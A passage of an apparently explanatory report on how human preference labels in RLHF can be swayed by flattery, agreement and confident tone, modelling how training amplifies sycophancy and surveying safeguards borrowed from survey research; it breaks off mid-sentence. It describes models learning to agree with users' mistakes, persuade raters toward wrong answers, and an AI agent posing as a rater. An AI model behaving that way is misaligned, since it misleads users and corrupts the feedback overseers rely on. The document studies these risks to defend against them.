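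new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. If every answer that agrees with the user's mistake scores d points more than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd). When raters choose agreement 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns a gap of d = 0.4. With that gap and β = 5, a model that agreed with 20 per cent of users' mistakes before training would agree with about 65 per cent afterwards.

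Rewards vary among answers that agree with a false belief and among answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues show that when training optimises weakly for reward, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When training optimises strongly, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, training has very little agreement to amplify.

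The difference in average reward comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, what counts is the average log-odds of those choices, which can differ from what most raters prefer in most pairs. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 55 per cent of raters choose the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 5 per cent do. The average is:

(9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + ln(0.05/0.95)) / 10 ≈ −0.11

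The result is negative, so the reward model favours correction on average, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs. A few errors that nearly all raters recognise can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement, but when few raters recognise an error, nothing offsets those preferences.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement with users in general, even when the subjects in its training data are balanced. If raters favour whichever view the user has expressed, they will reward agreement on both sides of a political question.

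Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher on 30 to 40 per cent.

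They then tested whether these scores predict what happens when a model's answers are selected for high reward. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and more likely to correct it on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some subjects and reduce it on others, which an overall average would hide.

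The experiment measured reward models, which can have flaws that their raters do not share. The researchers also instructed a model to agree or disagree, so the two sets of answers may have differed in ways other than agreement. Their theory explains how training spreads a preference already in the rewards, but the experiment does not establish how much of that preference came from people. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can reinforce a bias that raters do not favour when it accompanies higher-quality answers.

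Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement with a false belief because they think it kinder to the user or because they hold the same belief themselves. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who asks a question based on a mistaken belief will usually still hold that belief when rating the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that feedback from people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. If they are right, the problem applies to almost all user feedback, since users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

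## How manipulable are preference labels, in numbers?

The effect of raters' preference for agreement on training depends on how strong that preference is. Nobody has measured how much features such as agreement with the rater shift preference labels in general. The experiments so far involve tasks that have little in common, with results in percentage points, standard deviations and error rates. Converting these results to one scale gives a rough estimate that depends on several assumptions.

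### An influence term

Splitting the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula into a part for quality and a part for influence gives:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + b)

Δ is the difference in quality as the rater would judge it without the influence, and b is the push towards A (negative if the push is towards B). Δ and b are both in log-odds, so the push multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^b.

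Davidson and Beaver added a term like this to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to account for order effects, such as the advantage of playing white in chess, according to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025). *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) applies the idea to raters by giving each one a number for how strongly they favour some attribute, such as length. The number cancels out when both answers have the attribute.

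A compliment that raises the share of raters choosing an answer from 50 to 60 per cent has a b of about 0.41. The same compliment would raise a share of 80 per cent only to about 86 per cent, and a share of 95 per cent to about 97 per cent.

A push can also help the worse answer. A push of 0.41 raises that answer's share of the votes from 45 to 55 per cent, or from 5 to 7 per cent. It reverses the majority only if the favoured answer would otherwise have won between 40 and 50 per cent. Most of the risk is therefore in close pairs, and the comparisons that developers still send to people are often the difficult ones.

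The first assumption is that b is the same whatever the difference in quality between the answers. *Paired comparison models* criticises the chess version for assuming this about players of different strengths. Raters might ignore a compliment when one answer is plainly wrong, which would concentrate the risk even more in pairs of similar quality.

### Low, middle and high cases

A shift from a share p₀ to a share p₁ converts to:

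b = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

The smallest useful figure comes from *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007), which pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. In each experiment, half the sample heard two options in one order and half heard them in the other. An option gained 2.19 points on average from coming last, and more when the question was hard to understand.

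Changes of wording can have a larger effect. According to counts in a Runestone Academy statistics exercise, 60.6 per cent of Americans in 1976 supported permitting speeches in favour of communism when asked whether to forbid them, compared with 43.8 per cent when asked whether to allow them.

The British polling company YouGov tested an openly leading question. When asked neutrally, 20 per cent of Britons wanted to leave the European Convention on Human Rights and 48 per cent wanted to stay. When the question described leaving as a way to control who enters the country, 38 per cent were for leaving and 41 per cent against. Among people who gave a view, support for leaving rose from 29 to 48 per cent. A question that gave a reason to stay raised support for staying by 13 points, but it had much less effect on the split among people who gave a view, because most of the increase came from people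 who would otherwise have given none.

Arguments can also push people towards wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz alone or with a persuader. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, accuracy was 55.1 per cent, 15.1 points lower than for people who took the quiz alone. Human persuaders lowered it by 7.8 points.

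The table converts these results, together with two from earlier sections.

| Result | Share before and after the push | b |
|---|---|---|
| Option heard last instead of first | 2.2 points, near an even split | 0.09 |
| Labels for hate speech, under the layouts with the lowest and highest rates | 26.8% → 33.5% | 0.32 |
| AI arguing for wrong quiz answers | 29.8% → 44.9% wrong | 0.65 |
| "Forbid" in place of "allow", 1976 | 43.8% → 60.6% | 0.68 |
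| Leading question on the Convention | 29% → 48% | 0.80 |
| Raters approving wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.99 |

None of these people chose between two chatbot answers. Two studies of real preference labels suggest that features of an answer usually have a smaller effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analyzed Anthropic's data and found that no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, with 22 other features held constant. That makes b at most about 0.24. The statistical method pulled estimates towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger.

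Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. Ignoring ties, that gives b = ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. Votes from Arena give 0.36, while Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, gives only 0.10.

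These figures include cases where agreeing with the user was justified, so they don't measure influence alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters often favoured agreement most where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer still won by 23.4 points on Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, though it lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters rate answers to their own prompts, while Anthropic's annotators judged as if they had written the requests. The differences could come from that, or from the prompts and models in each dataset.

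Values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 cover most of this range. The low value fits a minor feature of the screen or a group of raters who resist flattery. The middle value is a reasonable guess for a feature that raters like, such as agreement. The high value applies when raters cannot check a persuasive answer. The demand experiments found that people can go further when someone openly asks them for a favour.

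To estimate how many labels are at risk, we also need to know how many pairs are close in quality. Wu reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63 per cent of Anthropic's pairs. If the quality gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and people disagree only because of the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard deviation of about 1.35 produces this level of agreement. We also assume that a feature is equally common in better and worse answers. The last two columns apply to pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature.

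| Case | b | 50% becomes | 80% becomes | 95% becomes | Average gain in share | Majorities reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 52% | 82% | 95% | 2 points | 3% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 60% | 86% | 97% | 7 points | 12% |
| High | 1.0 | 73% | 92% | 98% | 18 points | 27% |

This result depends heavily on the 63 per cent agreement rate. If raters agreed more often, fewer pairs would have close votes, and the same influence would reverse fewer majorities. Some raters also disagree because they want different things, but this calculation treats that disagreement as chance.

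### Why more raters do not help

Taking the majority verdict of several people is a good way to reduce random error. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) sets out the classic proof that, if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

When an influence pushes every rater in the same direction, adding raters to a majority vote makes their bias look more like a real difference in quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a compliment gives one of them a 60 per cent chance of being chosen by each rater. A majority of five raters picks that answer 68 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 about 85 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

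The effect is worse when the favoured answer is inferior. Suppose 45 per cent of raters would choose that answer without the compliment and 55 per cent with it. Without the compliment, a majority vote of 25 raters picks the worse answer about 31 per cent of the time, and increasing the number of raters to 101 lowers this to about 16 per cent. With the compliment, the same increase raises the error rate from about 69 to 84 per cent.

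*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that something they share has made each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If shared circumstances add noise but never push voters below even odds of being right, the majority of a large enough group will still almost certainly be right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine AI judges was right 72 per cent of the time, although nine independent judges of the same ability should have reached about 94 per cent. Questions that were hard for every judge explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Human raters may have less in common than language models do, but they all read the same answer, so their errors may also be correlated.

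A push can shift the overall share even if it reaches only some raters and they don't influence each other. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a push affects a fifth of labels and moves those by 15 points. The overall share then moves by 3 points, which makes b about 0.12.

Rechecking labels can fail for the same reason. Suppose a label has an even chance of being right, and a checker approves 80 per cent of right labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise that chance to 88 per cent. But if the checkers are also swayed by the compliment and approve 80 per cent of wrong labels, two approvals leave it at 50 per cent. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a quality-control system that treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

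### One interviewer for every interview

Survey researchers estimate interviewer effects by comparing interviewers with one another. If one interviewer conducts every interview, researchers cannot make this comparison, and the interviewer's effect becomes part of every average.

A model that collects ratings only of its own answers has the same problem as that single interviewer. If it makes every user a little more generous, its share of thumbs-up rises by the same amount whether its answers are good or bad, and no one can tell from the ratings how much of the share is due to generosity and how much to quality. Asking users to compare two of its answers avoids this problem only when the influence comes from features that both answers share.

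Adding other models would not fully restore the survey method, because models write different answers, and a difference in their ratings may reflect quality, influence or both. Survey interviewers are supposed to ask the same question, so a difference in the responses they get is an error.

Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this for preference labels. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose an answer with a compliment over one without. This could be because the answers are equally good and every rater has a bias of 0.4 towards the compliment, or because the answer with the compliment is better by 0.4 and no rater is biased. Every choice has the same probability under both explanations, so we can't tell them apart however many labels we collect.

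Developers can use preference labels to measure how much raters' biases differ, but not how much bias the raters share. If one rater picks complimentary answers over equally good plain ones 60 per cent of the time and another does so 69 per cent of the time, their biases differ by about 0.4 in log-odds. The labels are consistent with biases of 0 and 0.4, or of 0.4 and 0.8. To measure the shared bias, a developer needs information from outside the labels, such as an expert's verdict or an experiment that compares the same answer with and without the compliment.

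### Choosing the best of sixteen

A simple version of training on ratings is to have a model write 16 answers and keep the top-rated one.

Suppose that each answer's rating is its quality plus its influence, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for influence. The gap in quality between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, close to the 1.35 estimated from rater agreement.

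On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.118, so the winner's rating is about 1.97 above the average. Quality and influence contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances:

gain in quality = 1.766 × 1²/1.118 ≈ 1.58

gain in influence = 1.766 × 0.5²/1.118 ≈ 0.39

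The developer still gets about nine-tenths of the possible improvement, since selecting on quality alone would have gained 1.77. The chosen answer is much better than average and only slightly more manipulative. RLHF can therefore still make models more useful when influence on raters is moderate.

The trade-off gets worse if influence starts to vary more between answers. Training can cause this because it changes what the model writes, whereas selection only picks from what the model already writes. A model may start to rely on a persuasive style that it rarely used before, or learn to adapt its flattery to the user. With the standard deviation of quality held at 1, the results change as follows.

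| Standard deviation of influence | Gain in rating | Gain in quality | Gain in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

The chosen answer's rating doubles from the first row to the last, while its gain in quality halves. A developer who sees only ratings would think selection was working better. Influence also matters more relative to quality if quality starts to vary less, for instance because the model already answers most questions about as well as it can.

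Assuming that quality and influence are independent is optimistic, because an answer that agrees with a user's mistake gains influence by giving up accuracy. If quality and influence had a correlation of −0.5, selection in the last row would not improve quality, and any wider spread of influence would make the chosen answers worse than average.

Repeated training can also turn a moderate push into the model's usual behaviour. In the earlier example based on the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a push of 0.4 raised agreement with users' mistakes from 20 to about 65 per cent. With the same strength of training, the low case would raise it to only 29 per cent and the high case to 97 per cent.

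Ferrara and colleagues ran an experiment close to the high case. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 annotators whose votes favoured certain kinds of name, with an average bias of about 1.0. Between equally good answers, this makes the odds of preferring the favoured kind of name about 2.7 to 1. They then trained a model on the votes with Direct Preference Optimization. The model used both kinds of name equally often before training and the favoured kind 96 per cent of the time afterwards, or odds of 24 to 1.

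### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu deliberately damaged labels and measured what a reward model still learned. The experiment used Anthropic's public data, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the training pairs, then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

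The main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in the test pairs. Swapping about 16 per cent of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping about 33 per cent halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 points with 10 per cent of labels swapped, by 2.5 points with 20 per cent and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

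Wu warns that an accuracy check would miss this damage. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the damage looks milder, at least if the swaps are random. If raters split 95 to 5 on a pair, swapping 16 per cent of labels changes the expected split to 81 to 19. The log-odds fall by half, from 2.9 to 1.4, which weakens the training signal, but the same answer still wins.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar tolerance of noisy labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard test from 84.3 to 80.4 per cent, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7. A random label matches the original half the time, so these replacements are equivalent to swapping about 12 and 25 per cent of the labels.

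Swaps did far more damage when they were concentrated on close pairs. Wu again swapped 30 per cent of labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping the closest nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, the preferred answer changed in 23 per cent of test pairs when the clearest pairs were swapped and in 40 per cent when the closest were. Swapping a random half of the labels, which removes all the information in them, changed it in 44 per cent.

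This supports the concern about close pairs, though the swaps changed the labels much more than a push would. A push of 0.4 moves an even pair from 50 to 60 per cent, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

In the final test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose answers that scored no better than answers picked at random, yet its own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores also followed length more closely than those of the model trained on the original labels, so with no useful signal to learn from, it seems to have relied partly on length.

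The experiment was limited to one dataset and did not continue to reinforcement learning. Companies also typically use reward models with 7 billion parameters or more, which may tolerate more errors, as the larger model here did. The original labels also contained errors. Wu puts the rate at 10 to 15 per cent, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 per cent for the same data.

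The most serious limit of random swaps as a model of influence is that they have no direction. In the middle case, influence changes about 7 per cent of the labels on affected pairs, fewer than the 10 per cent of random swaps that lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one point. But all those changes favour the same feature, so they reverse the majority on 12 per cent of the affected pairs. Random swaps below 50 per cent reverse no majorities, given enough labels. An accuracy test would not detect this influence, because the test labels come from the same kind of raters, and a reward model that had learned to favour compliments would predict those labels better than one that had not.

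### An experiment to measure b

All the pieces of a direct measurement exist, but nobody has combined them. Researchers would take questions with known answers and write pairs of responses that range from nearly equal in quality to clearly different. Experts with unlimited time would judge each response.

Researchers would then write a second version of every response, adding one feature without changing any factual claim. The feature might be a compliment, a confident tone, extra length without extra content, or a sentence agreeing with the user. Experts who did not know the study's purpose would check that the two versions made the same claims. The researchers would ask raters to choose the more accurate response, so any effect of the feature on their choices would count as influence.

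Each rater would see one of four combinations of every pair, chosen at random:

| Which response has the feature | Predicted log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Neither | Δ |
| A only | Δ + b |
| B only | Δ − b |
| Both | Δ |

Half the difference between the second and third rows estimates b. Because the same responses appear with and without the feature, differences in quality cannot explain the result. The first and last rows test whether the feature cancels when both responses have it. Repeating the estimate for close and clear pairs would test the assumption that b is constant.

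The design should include both annotators and users who wrote the prompts themselves. If b for agreement is larger among the users, this would support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who write the prompts reward agreement more. Recording the time of each label would show whether b grows as raters tire.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three further checks on whether a label reflects a real preference: repeating items in a later session, asking the same question in different words, and randomising the order. Repeating items would measure how much of the disagreement is chance, and that measurement would replace the assumption behind the 1.35. The other two checks would give values of b for wording and order on the same scale as those for flattery and tone.

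A second part would measure how training changes the spread of influence. Researchers would take real answers from a model before, during and after RLHF, and have editors write plain versions that keep every claim. The difference in ratings between an original and its plain version would estimate that answer's influence. The standard deviation of these differences at each stage, after allowing for chance variation in the ratings, would replace the 0.5 in the selection example. The correlation between these differences and the experts' judgements of quality would replace the assumption that influence and quality are independent.

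The first part is affordable. For evenly matched pairs, detecting a b of 0.4 with 80 per cent probability takes about 100 labels in each of the second and third rows, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,600. Pairs with a clearer winner need more labels, because most raters make the same choice with or without the feature. Testing four features on two groups of raters for the smaller effect would take about 25,000 labels across those two rows, which would cost $25,000 to $250,000 at Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per preference.

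## Which safeguards from survey research transfer to feedback collection?

Survey researchers usually limit influence on respondents by changing the survey, for example by shuffling the questions or giving half the sample a different wording. They rarely try to make respondents themselves more resistant. These methods work on anything a researcher can vary without changing the subject of the question. In feedback collection, that includes the screen, the question, the choice of raters and who asks for the rating. Only some features of the system's answer can be varied this way, because changing its claims changes what raters are judging.

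### Who asks, and whose answer it is

Universities often ask teachers to leave the room while students fill in evaluation forms. Kenneth Feldman's 1979 review of research on these forms found that ratings tended to be higher when the teacher stayed and when students had to give their names.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is to have a separate form ask for the rating. The evidence that this would help is mixed. Students in Schneider's study rated an Amazon Echo as friendlier when the Echo itself asked, but Heyselaar found no such effect with desktop computers, and nobody seems to have published a test on a modern chatbot. A developer could easily run one by randomly assigning each user to be asked by either the chatbot or a plain form. However, fewer people would probably fill in a separate form, and those who did might have unusually strong feelings.

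Hiding the system's name can keep its reputation from influencing ratings. In a 1964 experiment by Allison and Uhl, beer drinkers gave similar ratings to several unlabelled beers but rated their usual brand higher once they could see the labels. Arena hides the names of its models until people have voted. Raters may still recognise a familiar style, which might explain why Arena's users favoured models from the company whose chatbot they had just been using. In RLHF, both answers often come from the same model, so hiding its name would not favour either one.

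### Random order and side

Eckman and colleagues suggest shuffling items so that no single order affects every rater in the same way. They cite a 2017 study that found order effects in two standard language datasets, and a 2024 study in which annotators became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as they labeled more of them.

When raters compare two answers, the developer can also randomise which one appears on the left. Suppose 60 per cent of raters would choose answer A if position didn't matter, and the left-hand answer gains 0.2 in log-odds. A then wins 65 per cent of the time on the left and 55 per cent on the right, which averages to 60. Randomising takes almost no effort, but it doesn't reduce the influence of a compliment in one of the answers, because the compliment moves with the answer.

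Randomizing the order of items conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the items whose labels would improve the model most. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe active learning as working in batches, so one compromise is to let the algorithm choose each batch and then shuffle the items within it.

### Testing the question

Split-ballot experiments transfer easily to preference labels, because a developer can show raters the same pair of answers with two different wordings of the question. Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 400 labels for each wording, or more if each rater supplies many of them. At $1 to $10 per label, the experiment would cost $800 to $8,000, and the developer could still use the labels for training. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' small experiments are the only ones described here that changed only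 the preference question.

The analysis needs more care than in an opinion poll because the developer has to check whether a wording favours one kind of answer. For instance, raters might choose longer answers more often when asked which is "more helpful" than when asked which is "more accurate".

A split-ballot experiment also can't show which wording is right. Coyne gives examples of questions that are meant to collect different judgements. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" has raters apply the designers' judgement, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an output gives them some say over the rules. If the two questions produce different labels, the developer has to decide which one they meant to ask.

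Before running a survey, researchers often ask a few people to think aloud as they answer, a method called cognitive interviewing. It can reveal that people understand a question differently from how the researchers meant it. In 1992 Floyd Fowler reported on questions that pretests had shown to be unclear. One asked how often people ate butter, and the share who said "never" rose sharply once the question excluded margarine.

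Asking raters to think aloud can reveal misunderstandings that statistical checks miss. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent labels, even if the developer meant something else. If the rater were thinking aloud, this would probably become clear within a few items.

Thinking aloud is less useful for detecting influence, because people often don't know what has swayed them. Nass and colleagues found this with polite ratings of computers. Raters may also be more careful than usual while someone is listening.

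Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether clearer wording or simpler language improves labels. They recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents often ignore links and pop-up explanations. OpenAI's rating screen for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind such links. Examples in the instructions also need testing, because annotators sometimes rely on them too heavily. If the better answer in every example is also the longer one, raters could learn to reward length.

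### Letting raters say they have no preference

A "no preference" option spares raters from inventing an opinion. It has not caused much of a problem in labelling so far, though some survey researchers worry that it also lets people avoid thinking. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the annotators could answer "don't know". These annotators did so less than 3 per cent of the time, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators could mark their labels as uncertain. They did so more often for some kinds of text, and the model trained on the labels also performed worse on those texts.

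Raters may use a tie option much more when they compare chatbot answers. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study said that neither answer was better in about 20 per cent of comparisons. Influence can most easily change the outcome in these close pairs, so recording them as ties would keep some weak preferences out of the training data. But a tie option only helps if raters notice that the answers are close, and a rater who prefers one answer because of a compliment will not feel that the answers are tied.

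Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer gives more information about close pairs. For Llama 2, Meta asked raters whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta reported in 2023 that its helpfulness reward model predicted about 81 per cent of choices when raters called an answer significantly better, but only about 55 per cent when they called the difference negligible. The question adds little work for raters, but the benefit disappears if the developer then reduces every rating to "chosen" and "rejected". The system can also influence how strong a preference raters report, since a persuasive answer may seem much better than it is.

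### Asking the same thing twice

Repeating some items in a later session shows how stable a rater's choices are. The main objection is cost, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items would be useful. If raters make the same choice about 80 per cent of the time, 500 repeated pairs are enough to estimate that share to within 3.5 percentage points. Most widely used preference datasets have no repeated items, so researchers can't run this check on them afterwards.

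Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show how repeats fit into a larger analysis. They start by splitting each label into four parts:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + rater's tendency + session noise

Item difficulty refers to errors that an ambiguous item causes for raters in general, a rater's tendency to errors that person makes consistently, and session noise to errors from passing states such as tiredness. To estimate a rater's tendency, researchers need the same person to label many items, and to estimate session noise, they need that person to label some items again.

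For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues add a term to their model for how each rater relates to each item, and allow the true label to differ between people. They applied the model to annotators' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for all the sources of variation they proposed. They also offer a test of whether raters on a task appear to share one standard. If they do, a majority vote makes sense, but if not, the developer might do better to keep the range of opinions.

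In this model, influence that affects all raters counts as part of the item. Repeating the item will not reveal this influence, since a rater who chooses an answer today because it compliments them may well choose it again next week.

Developers who use repeated items may also be tempted to remove inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so could change the majority verdict on harm for many requests, but they leave open whether it produces a better reward model. Some of those raters may have seen a real difference between two similar requests, or may hold a minority view. A safer approach is to give less weight to unstable labels on routine content, where strong opinions are unlikely, and to check whether any filter removes one group of raters more than others.

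### Attention checks and known answers

Surveys sometimes include an item such as "Choose yellow below" to catch people who aren't reading. These items are easy to add, but removing everyone who fails one can make a sample less representative. In 2014 Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that passing such checks was related to age, race and education. Passing also doesn't establish that someone is rating carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent ratings even among people who had passed. An AI agent posing as a paid participant could presumably pass these checks too.

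Items with known answers are more useful, and feedback collectors can use them more easily than pollsters, who rarely know a respondent's true opinion. Labelling projects already use them to test new annotators and monitor existing ones. To measure influence, the developer would include pairs in which the worse answer is more flattering or confident. The developer would then compare the share of raters who choose that answer with the share who choose a plain version of the same answer, to see how far the style sways them.

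A test of whether raters catch errors must include some that are hard to find. If it used only simple errors, such as the swapped digits that most of Beck and colleagues' participants caught, many raters who miss harder ones would pass.

Checking raters against known answers is a problem when the question has no single right answer. Coyne argues that checking them against the designers' labels makes sense when raters are supposed to apply the designers' judgement, but makes little sense when they are supposed to represent the public, because then disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn.

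*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a case where this would matter. Students and local community members labelled tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago. The students saw less aggression, while the community members flagged more tweets, partly to protect their neighbourhoods. A test based on the students' labels would have marked the community members as inaccurate, although they probably understood the tweets better.

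Penalties make this problem worse. According to Munir and colleagues, annotators often report that clients discourage subjective answers, and that they can lose pay or standing on a platform if they depart from the instructions. They learn to give the answer they think the client wants. Developers could reduce this pressure by limiting known-answer checks to factual questions and using most of those checks to estimate error rates rather than to withhold pay.

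### Records of time and behaviour

Survey organisations record paradata, which are details such as the time people spend on each screen. These records can trigger help during the survey. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which a message asking people to slow down worked without making more of them quit.

Paradata are less reliable for catching dishonesty. Olson and colleagues describe research that compared statistical warning signs, including interview length, with the records of three interviewers who had invented data. The signs helped in only some cases.

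Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that researchers using preference datasets can often get timestamps but cannot count on rater identifiers, and usually have no information about workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier. Researchers need identifiers to calculate how much labels depend on who gave them. They also need a record of earlier tasks to test whether reviewing disturbing material affects how the same people later compare ordinary answers.

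Keeping these records costs little, though detailed monitoring intrudes on raters' privacy and may encourage them to look busy. If users pressed the thumbs-up before they could have read the answer, a developer has good reason to ignore those ratings. But a long rating time does not rule out influence, as Wen and colleagues' reading task showed.

### Choosing, training and paying raters

Survey researchers select people at random where they can and weight the results to match the population. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter cite a 2016 study in which the Pew Research Center compared online samples with 20 benchmarks. The average error was 5.8 points for the best sample and about 8 for the worst. Pew's own panel, which it had recruited at random, was off by an average of 7.8 points, so random recruitment alone did not guarantee accuracy.

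Representativeness is harder to achieve in labelling than in surveys, because labelling projects often collect only about three labels per item. Three people cannot represent a population, so the developer has to aim for balance across the whole dataset. Weighting can help, but Eckman and colleagues warn that some online workers give false details about themselves to protect their privacy.

Choosing different raters does little to reduce influence. Age, politics and personality hardly predict which raters are inconsistent, and education protects survey respondents only to a limited extent. Expertise is more promising for factual questions, because experts can notice mistakes that a confident tone would hide from others. However, experts are scarce and expensive, and selecting for expertise makes raters less representative of the public.

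Training has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Olson and colleagues report that standard interviewer training has hardly changed since 1990. According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, annotators commonly receive a PDF of instructions and start work immediately, with quality checks only afterwards. Eckman and colleagues recommend first testing raters on items with known answers, then letting them report unclear instructions and monitoring their agreement as they work.

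Training can teach raters to apply a standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some participants a particular way to judge paths in a delivery game, and those participants' choices then followed it more closely. Whether training can also teach people to resist flattery is a separate question. Training also makes raters more alike, which helps when they are applying a company's policy but is counterproductive when they are supposed to represent different views.

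Paying more does not reliably produce better work. In 2009 Mason and Watts reported that people on Mechanical Turk did more tasks when the pay was higher but did not do them more accurately. Bonuses for good work can help when more effort improves the result. Ho and colleagues found this for proofreading in 2015, although a small bonus made no meaningful difference when people checked emissions data. A bonus will not help a rater who has no way to check a claim. Decent pay still matters for other reasons, including fairness to workers and keeping experienced raters.

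Some incentives improve accuracy by encouraging people to agree. In 2011 Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 ways of motivating workers to answer questions about a website. The most successful ones asked workers to think about how others would respond and tied their pay to those responses. Such incentives are useful when most people can find the right answer. If a confidently worded answer misleads most raters, the incentives reward them for predicting that others will be misled too.

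### Assigning styles at random

Survey researchers can measure interviewer effects by assigning respondents to interviewers at random. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described this method, called interpenetration, in 1946. Because the assignment is random, each interviewer's respondents should have similar opinions on average, so any difference in their answers larger than chance must come from the interviewers.

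Random assignment of interviewers to respondents often breaks down. A survey organisation may save on travel by giving each interviewer one area, which mixes the interviewer's effect with real differences between places. It may also send its best interviewers to the most difficult respondents. Interviewers differ in whom they persuade to take part, so even random assignment does not guarantee that they end up interviewing similar groups. *The anchoring method*, a paper from Statistics Canada's survey journal, warns that mistaking these differences for the interviewer's influence could lead an organisation to criticise interviewers who are doing well.

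Ignoring interviewer effects also causes errors. The same paper describes a large American health survey used in more than 1,000 published papers. Interviewer effects increased the variance of some of the survey's state averages at least tenfold, but two statisticians found no sign that many of the published papers had allowed for these effects.

#### The feedback equivalent

In feedback collection, an answer's style is the counterpart of a survey interviewer. A developer would keep the answer's claims fixed, write it in several styles or have several models rewrite it, and then randomly assign each rater a version. For example, the advice that dense bread needs longer to rise could appear in plain sentences, in a warm tone or under confident headings.

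Olson and colleagues describe a survey study with a similar design. It replaced human interviewers with animated characters that spoke in recorded human voices, to examine the effect of an interviewer's apparent race. A developer has even more control, because software can deliver the same content in many styles.

For a thumbs-up button, the analysis could use a simple model:

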